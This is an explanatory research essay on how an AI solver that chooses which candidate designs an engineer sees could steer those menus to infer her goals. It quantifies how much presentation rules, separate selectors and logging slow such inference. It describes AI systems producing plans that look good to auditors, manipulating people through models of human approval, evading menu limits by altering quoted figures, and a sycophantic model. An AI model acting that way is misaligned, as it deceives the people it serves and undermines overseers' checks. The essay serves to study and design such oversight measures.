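# Limiting a solver's control over which candidate outputs humans see

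## How picking from a menu tells a solver about people

An AI system working on a technical problem can often produce many acceptable answers, and a person then picks from the few they are shown. Each pick reveals something about what that person wants. If the same system chooses which answers to show and also sees the picks, it can experiment by showing two answers because the choice between them will be informative, whether or not they are the best two it has. This matters most for systems meant to know nothing about people. Developers can limit the system's control over the selection in several ways, but each may lower the quality of the answers people end up with.

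### The setting

An AI system that designs pumps for a town's waterworks might find many designs for each site that meet the flow and pressure requirements. The more reliable designs usually cost more. An engineer at the waterworks looks at a handful of the designs and picks one to build or rejects them all.

The *solver* is the AI system. The *pool* is the full set of acceptable designs it produces for one site. The *menu* is the few of these designs that the engineer sees, and the engineer is the *chooser*. The *choice record* is the stored list of menus and the chooser's pick from each. *Goal reconstruction* means inferring the chooser's goals from that record, in this case how much more she would pay for a given gain in reliability.

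The solver can influence what the engineer sees at four points. It shapes the pool, because if its search never visits low-cost designs, no later step can show them. It may decide which designs go from the pool to the menu. It may decide their order, which matters if the engineer tends to pick whatever comes first. It may also decide the timing, meaning which site comes up next and whether a rejected menu leads to a second one with slightly different designs. A *steered menu* is one the solver composes so that the pick reveals as much as possible about the chooser's goals.

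### The case for and against systems without a model of humans

Much work on AI safety has the system learn what people want from their stated preferences, behaviour or approval. In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged researchers to put more effort into systems that work without such learning. Their term "human models" includes any model of how people evaluate things, such as a predictor of which outcomes people would approve. What people approve can differ from what they would want on reflection, and much of the argument depends on that difference.

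Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about audits. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and people use their own judgement to inspect the plan before they build anything. If the system models human judgement well, its search can find bad plans that look good to the inspectors. If it knows only about transport, a plan that looks good is more likely to be good. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, and whose score then reflects skill at tests rather than knowledge of the material.

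They also argue that programming errors do more harm in a system that knows about people. An error that flips the sign of an objective is less harmful if the objective concerns abstract puzzles rather than human welfare. A small design change is also enough to turn a system that models humans accurately into one that manipulates them, since the same model predicts which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They give less weight to two other arguments, that a detailed simulation of a person might itself deserve moral concern and that a system that predicts agents might develop agent-like parts of its own.

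The essay concedes that such a system is hard to put to good use, because human preferences are the most direct source of information about what would be useful. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made a stronger version of this argument in terms of bits of information. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit about what people want halves the number of possibilities left. He argued that the most useful systems will be those that collect the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with that much information about human wishes understands people very well, whether or not anyone deliberately built in a human model. Systems without that information will hit a ceiling on performance, and Shah thought developers could accept this only in unusual circumstances, such as very strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of the rest.

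Garrabrant answered in a February 2021 conversation with Shah, transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). By then, his strongest reason for avoiding human modelling had become oversight. People who inspect the inside of a system may be able to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but telling harmless reasoning about people from the beginnings of manipulation is much harder. A ban on all human modelling would therefore give inspectors some chance of detecting violations.

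Garrabrant also held that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk. Without human guidance on how to reason, a system has to find its own way of reasoning through something like an evolutionary search, and the result may be alien and hard to understand. With human guidance, the system absorbs information about its guides, and inspectors no longer have a clear line to check. He did not claim to know which risk is greater, and he wanted researchers to study both. Shah granted that feedback on a system's reasoning brings in more information about humans than he had assumed, but he still rated the plan built on human guidance as more than a hundred times likelier to work. He agreed with Garrabrant that it was worth pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which bears on the pump case.

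A solver can learn about human wishes from a menu if it has access to the record of choices. A menu seems to avoid the quarrel because the solver needs to know only about pumps, and the engineer supplies the missing information about human wishes at the end, by picking. With seven designs and the option to reject them all, she has eight possible responses, so each response carries at most three of Shah's bits. Those bits make the outcome useful to the waterworks, and they also remain in the choice record.

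### From the choice record back to a model of the chooser

Kumar and Garrabrant noticed that information about people leaks into work that seems unrelated to them. Even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. Audits also leak information about people. When people reject a flawed design and debug the system that produced it, the whole process drifts towards designs that get past the audit. The essay treats this pressure as weaker than optimisation inside the system, which acts more often. Much of that difference disappears if a solver reads the record of people's choices, because it then receives human verdicts on every menu as it works.

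The inference uses routine statistics. A standard model of choice, the multinomial logit, assigns each design a value. For the pumps this could be V = b × reliability − a × cost, where a and b measure how much the engineer cares about money and about reliability. The probability that she picks a given design is exp(V) for that design, divided by the sum of exp(V) over everything on the menu. She usually picks the design she values most, and she errs most often when two designs are close in value. The solver needs no prior knowledge of what engineers tend to like, so it can start with a wide spread of guesses about a and b. After each pick, it multiplies its credence in each guess by the probability that guess gave to the pick, then rescales so that the credences sum to one. Guesses that fit her record of picks gain credence.

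A solver that starts out knowing nothing about people is at a real disadvantage, but a modest record of their choices can make up for it. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared learners that start from an uninformed guess about a person's trade-offs with learners that start from a language model's guess. Across seven datasets of choices in transport, vehicle purchase, consumer goods and finance, the language model's knowledge added 5 to 40 percentage points of accuracy before the first observed choice. The paper also measured how many other people's choices on the same task would give an equally good start. It took about six to forty people when judged by log-loss, which penalises confident errors, and at most about six when judged by plain accuracy on all but one dataset. In one of the datasets, a survey of Swiss intercity travellers, each person made nine choices, and at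 that rate forty people would supply 360. A few hundred choices can therefore replace what a language model has learned about people from text, at least for predicting choices among a few options with measurable attributes, though they would not replace its broader knowledge of human psychology.

Real options differ in many ways, so a single pick is ambiguous. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably liked the small classes and probably did not care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. People see this at once because they know what tends to matter to students, but a statistical model without that background cannot rule out either explanation. Their method gets the background from a language model, which writes reasons for choosing either option and condenses them into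 ten or fifteen named dimensions. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, preference models restricted to these kinds of dimensions predicted new choices better than models restricted to random ones. The named dimensions also make it possible to describe the method's conclusions about a person in ordinary language.

A solver that knows nothing about people cannot borrow in this way, but it can remove the ambiguity by showing two pumps that differ in only one respect. A solver can therefore gain more from controlling the menu when it starts out knowing less about people.

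Companies already train AI systems on records of people's choices, though these systems know a good deal about people to begin with. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company releases new versions several times daily to train on users' responses. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Neither case involved steered menus, and OpenAI could not attribute the effect to the ratings alone. But the GPT-4o case is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared from a model of approval, and it happened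 without any deliberate attempt to study people.

### What choices can and cannot reveal

Two people with different goals may make the same picks, and then a solver cannot tell their goals apart from the record of their choices. A goal is *identifiable* if enough behaviour of the right sort would single it out. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why a goal may not be identifiable.

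Amin and Singh call one reason *representational unidentifiability*. Some differences between goals are only differences of notation. If the engineer never errs, doubling both a and b changes none of her picks, and neither does adding the same amount to the value of every outcome, including the rejection of the whole menu. Amin and Singh liken this to counting a reward in dollars or in cents. They also include the case of someone who is indifferent to everything, since such a person could produce any record of picks. No menu resolves these differences, but they matter little because the exchange rate between money and reliability is the same in any units.

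A chooser's errors can make her choices somewhat more informative. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain ambiguous even after infinitely many comparisons. Choices made without error reveal only the order in which a person ranks the options, but if her errors follow the logit model, their frequency also shows how strongly she prefers one option to another. Under this model, an engineer who picks the sturdier pump 19 times in 20 cares more about the difference than one who picks it 11 times in 20. The result depends heavily on the exact pattern of errors and on unlimited data, so a real record of choices would give a rougher estimate of how strong her preferences are.

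The other reason is *experimental unidentifiability*, where the goals differ in substance but the situations so far have not revealed the difference. Suppose every menu contains one pump that is both the cheapest and the most reliable. The engineer picks it each time, and her choices fit any exchange rate between money and reliability. Now suppose a menu offers a cheap pump and a more reliable, more expensive one. If she takes the more expensive pump, the extra reliability is worth at least the extra money to her, and the price difference can be raised in the next menu to find out where she stops.

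Amin and Singh illustrate the same point with a maze. An agent always takes the shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that happens to lie on a shortest route, and the original layout can't show which. Once the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new routes show that it also values y. In a further layout, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how much it values y. In the pump example, quiet running might play the role of y. If the cheap designs in every menu are also the quiet ones, the engineer's choices can't show whether she cares about noise. One menu with two pumps that differ in noise but match in cost and reliability can settle the question.

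A solver that controls the menu can exploit this second kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that when an experimenter chooses the environments, a few well-chosen ones can be enough. A solver that composes its own menus has the same power, except that it can show only designs that solve the problem. If someone else composes the menus, the solver has to wait for informative comparisons to come up by chance.

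*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds a complication that better menus may not remove. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both a person's goal and how the person turns goals into actions. An engineer who always picks the sturdy pump may value reliability, or she may value low cost and choose wrongly every time. Any goal fits any behaviour if the observer can assume suitable mistakes. Preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify the true goal, because a goal and its exact opposite can yield explanations of similar complexity.

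This is less of a safeguard than it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes that the observer knows exactly how the person behaves, and so can predict her picks perfectly. A solver with that knowledge could produce designs that the engineer would approve without working out what she wants. The danger that Kumar and Garrabrant describe comes from a model of what humans approve, which is the information a record of choices contains.

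### Four families of limits and two measures

The proposed limits apply at different stages between the pool of designs and the record of choices. A fixed or random *presentation rule* sets in advance which designs go on the menu and in what order, for example the five cheapest or five drawn by lot. A *selector*, a trusted process separate from the solver, can apply the rule. Caps on menu size and the number of queries limit how much information the choice record can hold. Logging each menu with the pool it came from lets auditors check later whether the solver steered the choices.

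Two measures apply to every limit on the solver's control over menus. The *slow-down factor* is the number of choices a solver needs to reach a given accuracy about the goal under the limit, divided by the number it needs with steered menus. A factor of ten means that the solver needs a hundred picks to learn what it would have learned from ten picks with steered menus. The *usefulness loss* is how much the limit lowers the quality of the answer people end up with. A limit that slows the solver's learning can also worsen the answer. If a menu has only one pump on it, the engineer can reveal only whether that pump is acceptable, and she may end up building it while a design she would have liked better stays in the pool.

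## Measuring how fast choices reveal a goal

Measuring how much a limit slows a solver down requires knowing how fast the solver would learn without it. That speed depends on four assumptions: which goals the chooser might have, how uncertain the solver is at the start, how the chooser turns a goal into a pick, and how accurate a reconstruction of the goal must be before it matters. The slow-down factor is the number of choices the solver needs with the limit divided by the number it needs without it, and both counts must use the same four assumptions. The factor means little without them, since in the calculations below random menus slow a solver by a factor of 5 under one set of assumptions and by 200 under another. The factor never falls below one because, as *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) points out, a learner that chooses its own questions can always imitate one that takes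 them as they come.

### Turning a menu into a question about one number

In the simplest useful case, the goal has one unknown. The engineer's preference between pumps depends only on the ratio of her weight for money, a, to her weight for reliability, b, so let w = b / (a + b). Then w lies between 0 and 1, and is near 1 if she cares mostly about reliability. Cost and reliability are each scaled from 0 to 1 across the pool.

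The engineer's choice between two pumps shows whether w is above or below a threshold, t. Suppose one pump is more reliable by Δr and more expensive by Δc. The engineer prefers it if w × Δr exceeds (1 − w) × Δc, which rearranges to w > Δc / (Δr + Δc). The right-hand side is t, so whoever picks the two pumps also sets the threshold. If the more reliable pump costs 0.3 more and is 0.3 more reliable, t is 0.5. If it costs 0.3 more and is only 0.1 more reliable, t is 0.75, and only an engineer who cares a great deal about reliability will choose it.

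Suppose the solver starts out considering every value of w equally likely and needs to narrow w down to an interval 0.01 wide. It could then predict the engineer's pick from about 99 in 100 two-pump menus with evenly spread thresholds, because only a threshold inside the interval leaves any doubt. An engineer with w = 0.60 would pay 1.50 units of cost for one unit of reliability, and one with w = 0.61 would pay 1.56.

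### Bits and entropy

One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in the same unit. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a hundred have log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Two possibilities with a 90–10 split have only 0.47 bits, because the likelier one is usually true.

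If one player draws an item from a known distribution and the other identifies it by asking yes-or-no questions, the best strategy needs between H and H + 1 questions on average, where H is the distribution's entropy in bits. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) extends this classic result to players who sometimes lie. Finding w to within 0.01 amounts to finding one of a hundred equal cells, so it takes at least log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 choices on average, however the two-pump menus are composed.

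The information in a choice is the expected drop in the solver's entropy about the goal. When the engineer never errs, this equals the entropy of her answer as the solver sees it in advance. The solver therefore learns most from a menu when it thinks either option is equally likely to be chosen, and learns nothing when it can already predict the choice. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) proves that picking the most informative menu each time is also the best policy over a whole series, provided the learner can construct any options it likes and the chance of an error does not depend on how closely matched the options are. The paper also shows that little information is lost when the odds are slightly uneven. A menu with 60–40 odds still yields 0.97 bits, compared with 1 bit at even odds, so a solver limited to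 the real designs in a large pool loses very little.

### One weight and an engineer who never errs

A steering solver first shows the engineer a pair of pumps with a threshold of 0.5. Either choice rules out half the range for w. Each later pair has its threshold in the middle of the remaining range, so after n choices the range is 1/2ⁿ wide. Six choices leave a width of 0.0156 and seven leave 0.0078. For an engineer with w = 0.62, the first four thresholds would be 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the seventh choice would narrow w to between 0.617 and 0.625.

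Now suppose that each threshold is random, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After n choices, the solver knows only that w lies between the nearest threshold below it and the nearest above. Since the solver considers every w equally likely, w is also a random point. Together, w and the n thresholds make n + 1 random points, which cut the range into n + 2 gaps. By symmetry, each gap has the same average length, 1/(n + 2). The interval around w consists of the two gaps on either side of it, so its average width is 2/(n + 2). Setting this equal to 0.01 gives n = 198, so the slow-down factor is 198 / 7, or about 28.

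Random menus reveal the goal slowly because most of them come when the range is already narrow and a random threshold will probably miss it. Once the range has narrowed to 0.02, only one random threshold in fifty lands inside it, and the solver could have predicted the other forty-nine picks. A threshold inside the range splits it at a random place and yields 0.72 bits on average. The average random choice at that stage therefore yields about 0.014 bits, compared with one bit for a steered choice. This gap grows as the range narrows, so the advantage of steering depends heavily on the accuracy required.

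| Required width | Steered choices | Random choices | Slow-down factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 198 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,998 | 200 |

### An engineer who errs at a constant rate

People misread specifications, get distracted and change their minds. If the engineer makes at most one mistake in the whole series, the number of steered choices rises from seven to roughly nine or ten, according to the formula that Dagan and colleagues derived for a player who lies a limited number of times. A steady error rate raises the number more. Suppose she picks the pump she likes less 20% of the time, however large the difference between the two.

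Halving no longer works, because one wrong pick would throw away the half that contains w. The solver can instead keep a probability for every value of w and place each threshold at the median of that distribution. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this rule to Horstein, who devised it for sending a number over a noisy line. It also cites later proofs that the rule minimises the remaining entropy and that the expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. If 20% of her picks are wrong, the solver multiplies the probability of every value on the side she picks by 1.6 and of every value on the other side by 0.4. A wrong pick lowers the probability of the true w, but later correct picks raise it again.

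Each choice now carries at most 1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits, where H(0.2) = 0.72 is the entropy of an event with a 20% chance. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) shows that dividing the starting entropy by this capacity gives the number of choices needed to leading order, as both a lower and an upper bound. Here that is 6.64 / 0.28, or about 24 choices. Being confident in the answer takes more choices. An older bound by Burnashev and Zigangirov, which Gretta and Price quote, guarantees the right cell with 90% probability after about 43 choices on average.

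Errors of this kind reduce the information from random menus by about the same proportion. A random threshold that lands in the range still in doubt yields about 0.19 bits instead of 0.72, so the number of choices needed rises from 198 to roughly 750. The slow-down factor stays near 30, so these errors don't reduce what a limit can achieve.

### Errors in close contests

The logit model makes errors likelier in close contests. For a menu of two pumps, the probability that the engineer picks the sturdier one is

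p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(w − t))),

where the slope s measures how decisive she is. At s = 20 she takes the pump she prefers 73% of the time when the threshold is 0.05 away from w, 88% of the time when it is 0.1 away, and 98% of the time when it is 0.2 away. The same logistic curve underlies most training of language models on human comparisons, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in their survey.

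*Fisher information* is the usual tool for working out how many choices are needed to estimate w under such a model. It measures how much one choice improves the precision of the estimate. For a yes-or-no choice, it equals the square of the rate at which p changes with w, divided by p(1 − p). On the logistic curve that rate is s × p(1 − p), so each choice contributes s² × p(1 − p). After n choices, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√(n × information per choice).

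A steering solver puts the threshold at its best estimate of w, where p is close to one half, and collects s²/4 per choice. With random thresholds, the solver collects the average of s² × p(1 − p) over all t between 0 and 1. If w is not close to either end of this range, p falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t moves from 0 to 1. The rate of this fall is s × p(1 − p), so its average over the range is about 1, and the average of s² × p(1 − p) is about s. The slow-down factor is therefore about s²/4 divided by s, which is s/4.

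A standard error of 0.01 requires total information of 1/0.01², or 10,000. At s = 20, a steered choice contributes 100 and a random one 20, so the solver needs 100 steered choices or 500 random ones, five times as many. The steered count is slightly too low, because the solver first has to find roughly where w is. A threshold 0.05 away from w loses only about a fifth of the information, so this search adds only a few choices.

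The accuracy standard here differs slightly from the earlier one. An interval with a standard deviation of 0.01 is about 0.035 wide, and without errors a solver reaches that width in 5 steered or 56 random choices, a factor of 11. Errors in close contests cut that factor by about half at this accuracy. They cut it much further at higher accuracy, because the errorless factor keeps rising while the logistic factor stays at s/4.

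This happens because a steering solver gains its advantage by asking about ever finer differences, which people judge least reliably. If the threshold is 0.01 below w, the engineer picks the sturdier pump only 55 times in 100. Each choice then gives about 0.007 bits of information about whether the threshold is 0.01 below w or 0.01 above it. The solver can only repeat similar menus and average the results, so its error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, as it does with random menus. The useful thresholds lie in a band about 4/s wide around w. At s = 20 this band covers a fifth of the range, so one random menu in five falls inside it, and a solver that loses control over the menu wastes at most the other four.

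Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern with a different model in *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise*. A learner looks for a threshold on a line, and a random shift of up to σ displaces each question before the answer comes, much as if the engineer misread the price difference. Without the shift, the best possible error after n questions falls as 1/n for random questions and exponentially for chosen ones. With the shift, it falls as √(σ/n) for random questions and as σ/√n for chosen ones, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 1/σ times as many random questions as chosen ones. This agrees with s/4 if the range of the shift is as wide as the band of useful thresholds.

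Two facts make this result less discouraging for limits. First, the number of extra choices rises even though the factor falls. At this accuracy, random menus require about 50 additional choices for the errorless solver and 400 for the logistic one. A waterworks that buys twenty pumps a year would take twenty years to supply those 400 choices. Second, the solver partly controls the slope, which equals (a + b) × (Δr + Δc). A pair that differs more in both cost and reliability can keep the same threshold and produce more decisive picks. If steering doubled the slope to 40 while random menus stayed at 20, the solver would need 25 choices with steering and 500 with random menus, a factor of 20. The solver could not increase the slope indefinitely. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also answer unreliably when two items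 have too little in common, and their method selects pairs at a moderate distance.

### What the solver knows at the start

All these counts assume that the solver initially assigns equal probability to every w. A solver trained on human text might start with a good estimate of what waterworks engineers want.

In the errorless case, if the solver already knows w to within an interval 0.1 wide, steering takes 4 choices to reach a width of 0.01 instead of 7. Random thresholds spread over the whole range still take about 189 choices instead of 198, because the final width depends on how densely thresholds fall near w, which prior knowledge does not change. The slow-down factor rises from 28 to 47, but this does not mean better protection, because the solver could predict the choice from nine menus in ten before seeing any picks.

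In the logistic case, a solver that starts with a standard deviation of τ already has information equal to 1/τ². Subtracting this from the 10,000 it needs gives the number of choices that remain at s = 20.

| Starting standard deviation of w | Steered choices | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (every value equally likely) | 100 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 96 | 480 |
| 0.02 | 75 | 375 |
| 0.0125 | 36 | 180 |
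| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The factor is 5 in every row except the last, but the number it multiplies falls to zero. A limit protects little when the solver's starting uncertainty is already close to the accuracy it needs, and for many purposes that accuracy may be coarse. If knowing w to within 0.1 is enough to produce designs that the engineer will approve, a solver that starts with that accuracy doesn't need to observe any choices, so no rule about menus will slow it down.

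Vague prior knowledge of a goal helps a solver surprisingly little when the required accuracy is high. Prior knowledge with a standard deviation of 0.1 helps as much as one steered choice or five random ones. The head start that Arcanjo, Li and Stein measured for a language model suggests that a solver can learn from text what people in general want. Limits on menus can protect information about how far one engineer departs from that average, because this is harder to get from text and the solver would have to learn it from her picks.

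Prior knowledge can also mislead the solver. Suppose it starts with a standard deviation of 0.02 but its central guess is off by 0.1. It then needs at least 225 steered choices to bring its estimate within 0.01 of the truth, more than twice as many as a solver with no prior knowledge would need.

### Goals with many dimensions

Pumps also differ in noise, size, energy use and ease of repair, and each attribute adds a weight. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies how chosen and unchosen comparisons differ. Its method for chosen comparisons repeats the halving search in each dimension. It keeps the set of weights that fit all answers so far, finds a plane that cuts this set in half along one dimension, and constructs a pair of options whose comparison shows which side the true weights are on. With m attributes and an allowed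 error of ε, it needs on the order of m × log(√m/ε) choices. For ten attributes and an error of 0.01, this is nine searches of about eight halvings each, or about 72 choices.

When the learner can't control the comparisons, the result depends on whether it has to predict future picks or recover the weights behind them. Ge and colleagues show that it can learn to predict an errorless chooser's picks from a number of choices roughly proportional to m/ε, provided that future menus resemble past ones. Recovering the weights may be impossible. In their counterexample, every pair contains one option that is better in every attribute, so the choices reveal nothing about the weights and the slow-down factor is infinite. This difference matters for safety because a solver can predict picks from ordinary menus without knowing the weights. To find an unusual design that the engineer would approve, it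 may need to know how she trades off attributes that never conflict in ordinary menus.

Errors can help the solver here because, if they follow a known logistic curve, their frequency is informative even for such lopsided pairs. Ge and colleagues extend an earlier proof that, with such errors, comparisons the solver doesn't choose are enough to estimate the weights, as long as the menus vary in every direction. When the solver does choose the comparisons, their method handles errors by repeating each question many times and taking the majority answer. At a waterworks, the repeats could be pairs at different sites that pose the same trade-off.

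Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, worked out how many random comparisons a learner needs in d dimensions when people choose by the logistic curve. Their parameter β plays the role of the slope s. Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants, the count is

- d / (β²ε²) if choices are very noisy (β below about 1),
- d / (βε²) for β between 1 and 1/ε,
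- d / ε if choices are nearly free of error (β above 1/ε).

With d = 1, β = 20 and ε = 0.01, the middle formula gives the 500 random choices found above. All three counts grow in proportion to d. Steered counts grow at about the same rate, since the solver has to learn each weight either way. Learning ten weights therefore takes about ten times as many choices as learning one, with or without a limit, and the slow-down factor stays roughly the same.

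The gap can be much wider when the solver wants an exact ranking of a whole pool. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) considers n items described by d attributes and a person who prefers items closer to some ideal point. Most rankings are impossible because no ideal point would produce them. For 100 pumps with three attributes, the paper's formula gives about 20 billion possible rankings, so identifying the right one takes at least 35 errorless comparisons. Its algorithm adds the pumps one at a time and asks about a pair only if earlier answers don't settle it, which keeps the average number of questions within a constant multiple of d × log n. With randomly chosen pairs, even a 50% chance of determining the ranking takes about 3,900 of the 4,950 possible pairs. But an exact ranking requires the right answer to every close comparison, so neither method has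 a realistic chance of finding it if the person errs on those.

Prior knowledge helps more as the number of dimensions increases. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on the number of questions that rise with the dimension and fall as the starting range narrows. Halving the range of every weight saves one bit per dimension. A solver that knows only that people prefer pumps to be cheap, quiet and small has already saved one bit on each of those attributes.

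Knowing which attributes matter helps even more. Suppose a pump has fifty measurable attributes and the engineer cares about five. By the proportional rule and the one-weight counts at s = 20, a solver that has to treat all fifty alike needs about 5,000 steered choices to reconstruct the goal. A solver that has learned from human text which five matter needs about 2,500 random ones, half as many, even though the first solver had full control of its menus.

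## What experiments show about the value of composing the menu

Several research groups have compared learners that choose their own questions with learners that take questions as they come. The measured advantage of choosing ranges from nothing to roughly tenfold. Much of that variation depends on each group's baseline and on how its learner picked questions. In nearly all of this work, a program chooses the questions.

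### Learning rewards from chosen mazes

Amin and Singh used a binary search to prove that a few well-chosen environments can be enough to learn an agent's rewards. In their setting, the agent moves between d states, each with an unknown reward, and the learner sees what the agent would do from every state. If the learner can make any action lead to any state, the number of environments it needs grows only as log(d/ε), where ε is the error allowed in each reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

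The learner first finds the best and worst states. It groups the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay or move to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward, so each experiment eliminates half the candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. For the next experiment, the learner raises α for that state if the agent gambled and lowers it if the agent stayed. Each round halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once.

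With 100 states and an allowed error of 0.01, the learner needs about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 for the worst and 7 for all the rest. But each of the last 7 experiments reveals 98 decisions, and an engineer who makes one pick per menu would need more than 800 picks to reveal as much. The number of picks needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknown rewards, as it did in Ge and colleagues' method for pumps with many attributes. A solver also can't offer an engineer a gamble between the best pump and the worst, and Amin and Singh themselves call such complete control unrealistic.

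Their second result covers a learner that can only pick from a given set of environments. A greedy learner picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, watches the agent and repeats. Amin and Singh prove that this rule does nearly as well as the best possible plan for n experiments if it may run more than n. The number of experiments grows by a logarithmic factor, which is about seven if the greedy learner may fall short by a thousandth of the original range of possibilities. A solver could therefore get most of the advantage by choosing the most informative menu available at each step, without planning a long series of menus.

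Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The learner put up walls and then saw which way the agent would go from every square. Its error was its largest mistake about the value of any one square, averaged over 20 simulations. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two learners that used random mazes. An error of 0.27 is small enough to tell the rewarding squares from the empty ones, whereas a learner with an error of 1 could miss a small reward altogether. A learner that saw only one maze had an error above 5, even with the best of 100 mazes.

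The greedy learner reached an error of 0.97 after 16 mazes, so the slow-down factor at that accuracy is 25/16, or about 1.6. This is small compared with the factor of 28 calculated for an errorless engineer with one weight. One reason is that the greedy learner could only choose the most informative of ten random mazes in each round. Another is that every maze, chosen or random, revealed a whole map of decisions. The factor would probably be larger at a stricter accuracy, because the random learners' error levelled off while the greedy learner's was still falling. Amin and Singh suggest that typical random mazes provided no further information.

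The result is more worrying for anyone designing a limit because the control was limited. Choosing among ten random draws was enough to cut the error by more than two thirds, and a solver that can reject a random menu and ask for another has the same kind of choice.

### When someone else sets the tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied what happens when the learner loses control over the tasks. In their model, a person has the same unknown preferences in every task, such as courtesy towards pedestrians when driving, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking successfully. A learner that sets the tasks can identify the preferences to within ε after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). It has the person choose between a state of unknown value and a neutral one, attaches a known bonus or penalty to the first,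 and adjusts the amount by binary search until it finds the point where the person's choice changes.

If someone else sets the tasks, the learner proposes what to do in each one, and the person demonstrates her own choice only when the proposal is worse than hers by more than ε. The learner tracks the region of preferences that fit all her corrections so far, and acts on the preferences at its centre. Each correction cuts the region through the centre, which limits the total to at most 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε) corrections for d unknown weights, or about 1,570 for ten weights and ε = 0.01. Amin and colleagues also prove that the worst case requires at least on the order of d × log(1/ε) corrections.

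This bound limits the learner's mistakes but doesn't guarantee that it identifies the preferences. If the same task comes up every day, the learner copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing further. At the waterworks, a solver that loses control of the menus might likewise predict the engineer's usual picks without learning what she would think of an unusual design, as with Ge and colleagues' lopsided pairs. This gap in what the solver learns is a protection only while the menus stay similar.

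Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can't change the available options but can change the task's reward. It can again identify the preferences, provided the options differ enough from each other in every respect. At the waterworks, this could be a solver that doesn't choose the pumps on the menu but does quote their prices or delivery dates. By changing the quotes from one menu to the next, it could run much the same search as if it chose the menus itself. A presentation rule therefore has to cover both the designs and the figures printed beside them.

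### A tenfold gain in training language models

Developers of language models want to use fewer comparisons because human judgements are expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Developers train a reward model to predict these picks, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The prompt corresponds to the pump site, the candidate responses to the pool, and the two responses shown to the menu.

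Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a learner that composes these menus (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). For each prompt, a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters writes 16 responses. A hundred small networks, each fitted separately to the choices made so far, estimate the probability that the rater will prefer one response to another. The learner shows the rater the pair on which these estimates differ most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the most informative pair was one response that called it positive and one that called it neutral. Both responses in the least informative pair called it positive, in different words.

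The rater was a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It chose responses at random, with probabilities given by the logit model. Asghari and colleagues measured performance by how strongly this rater preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their learner performed as well as a model trained offline on 200,000.

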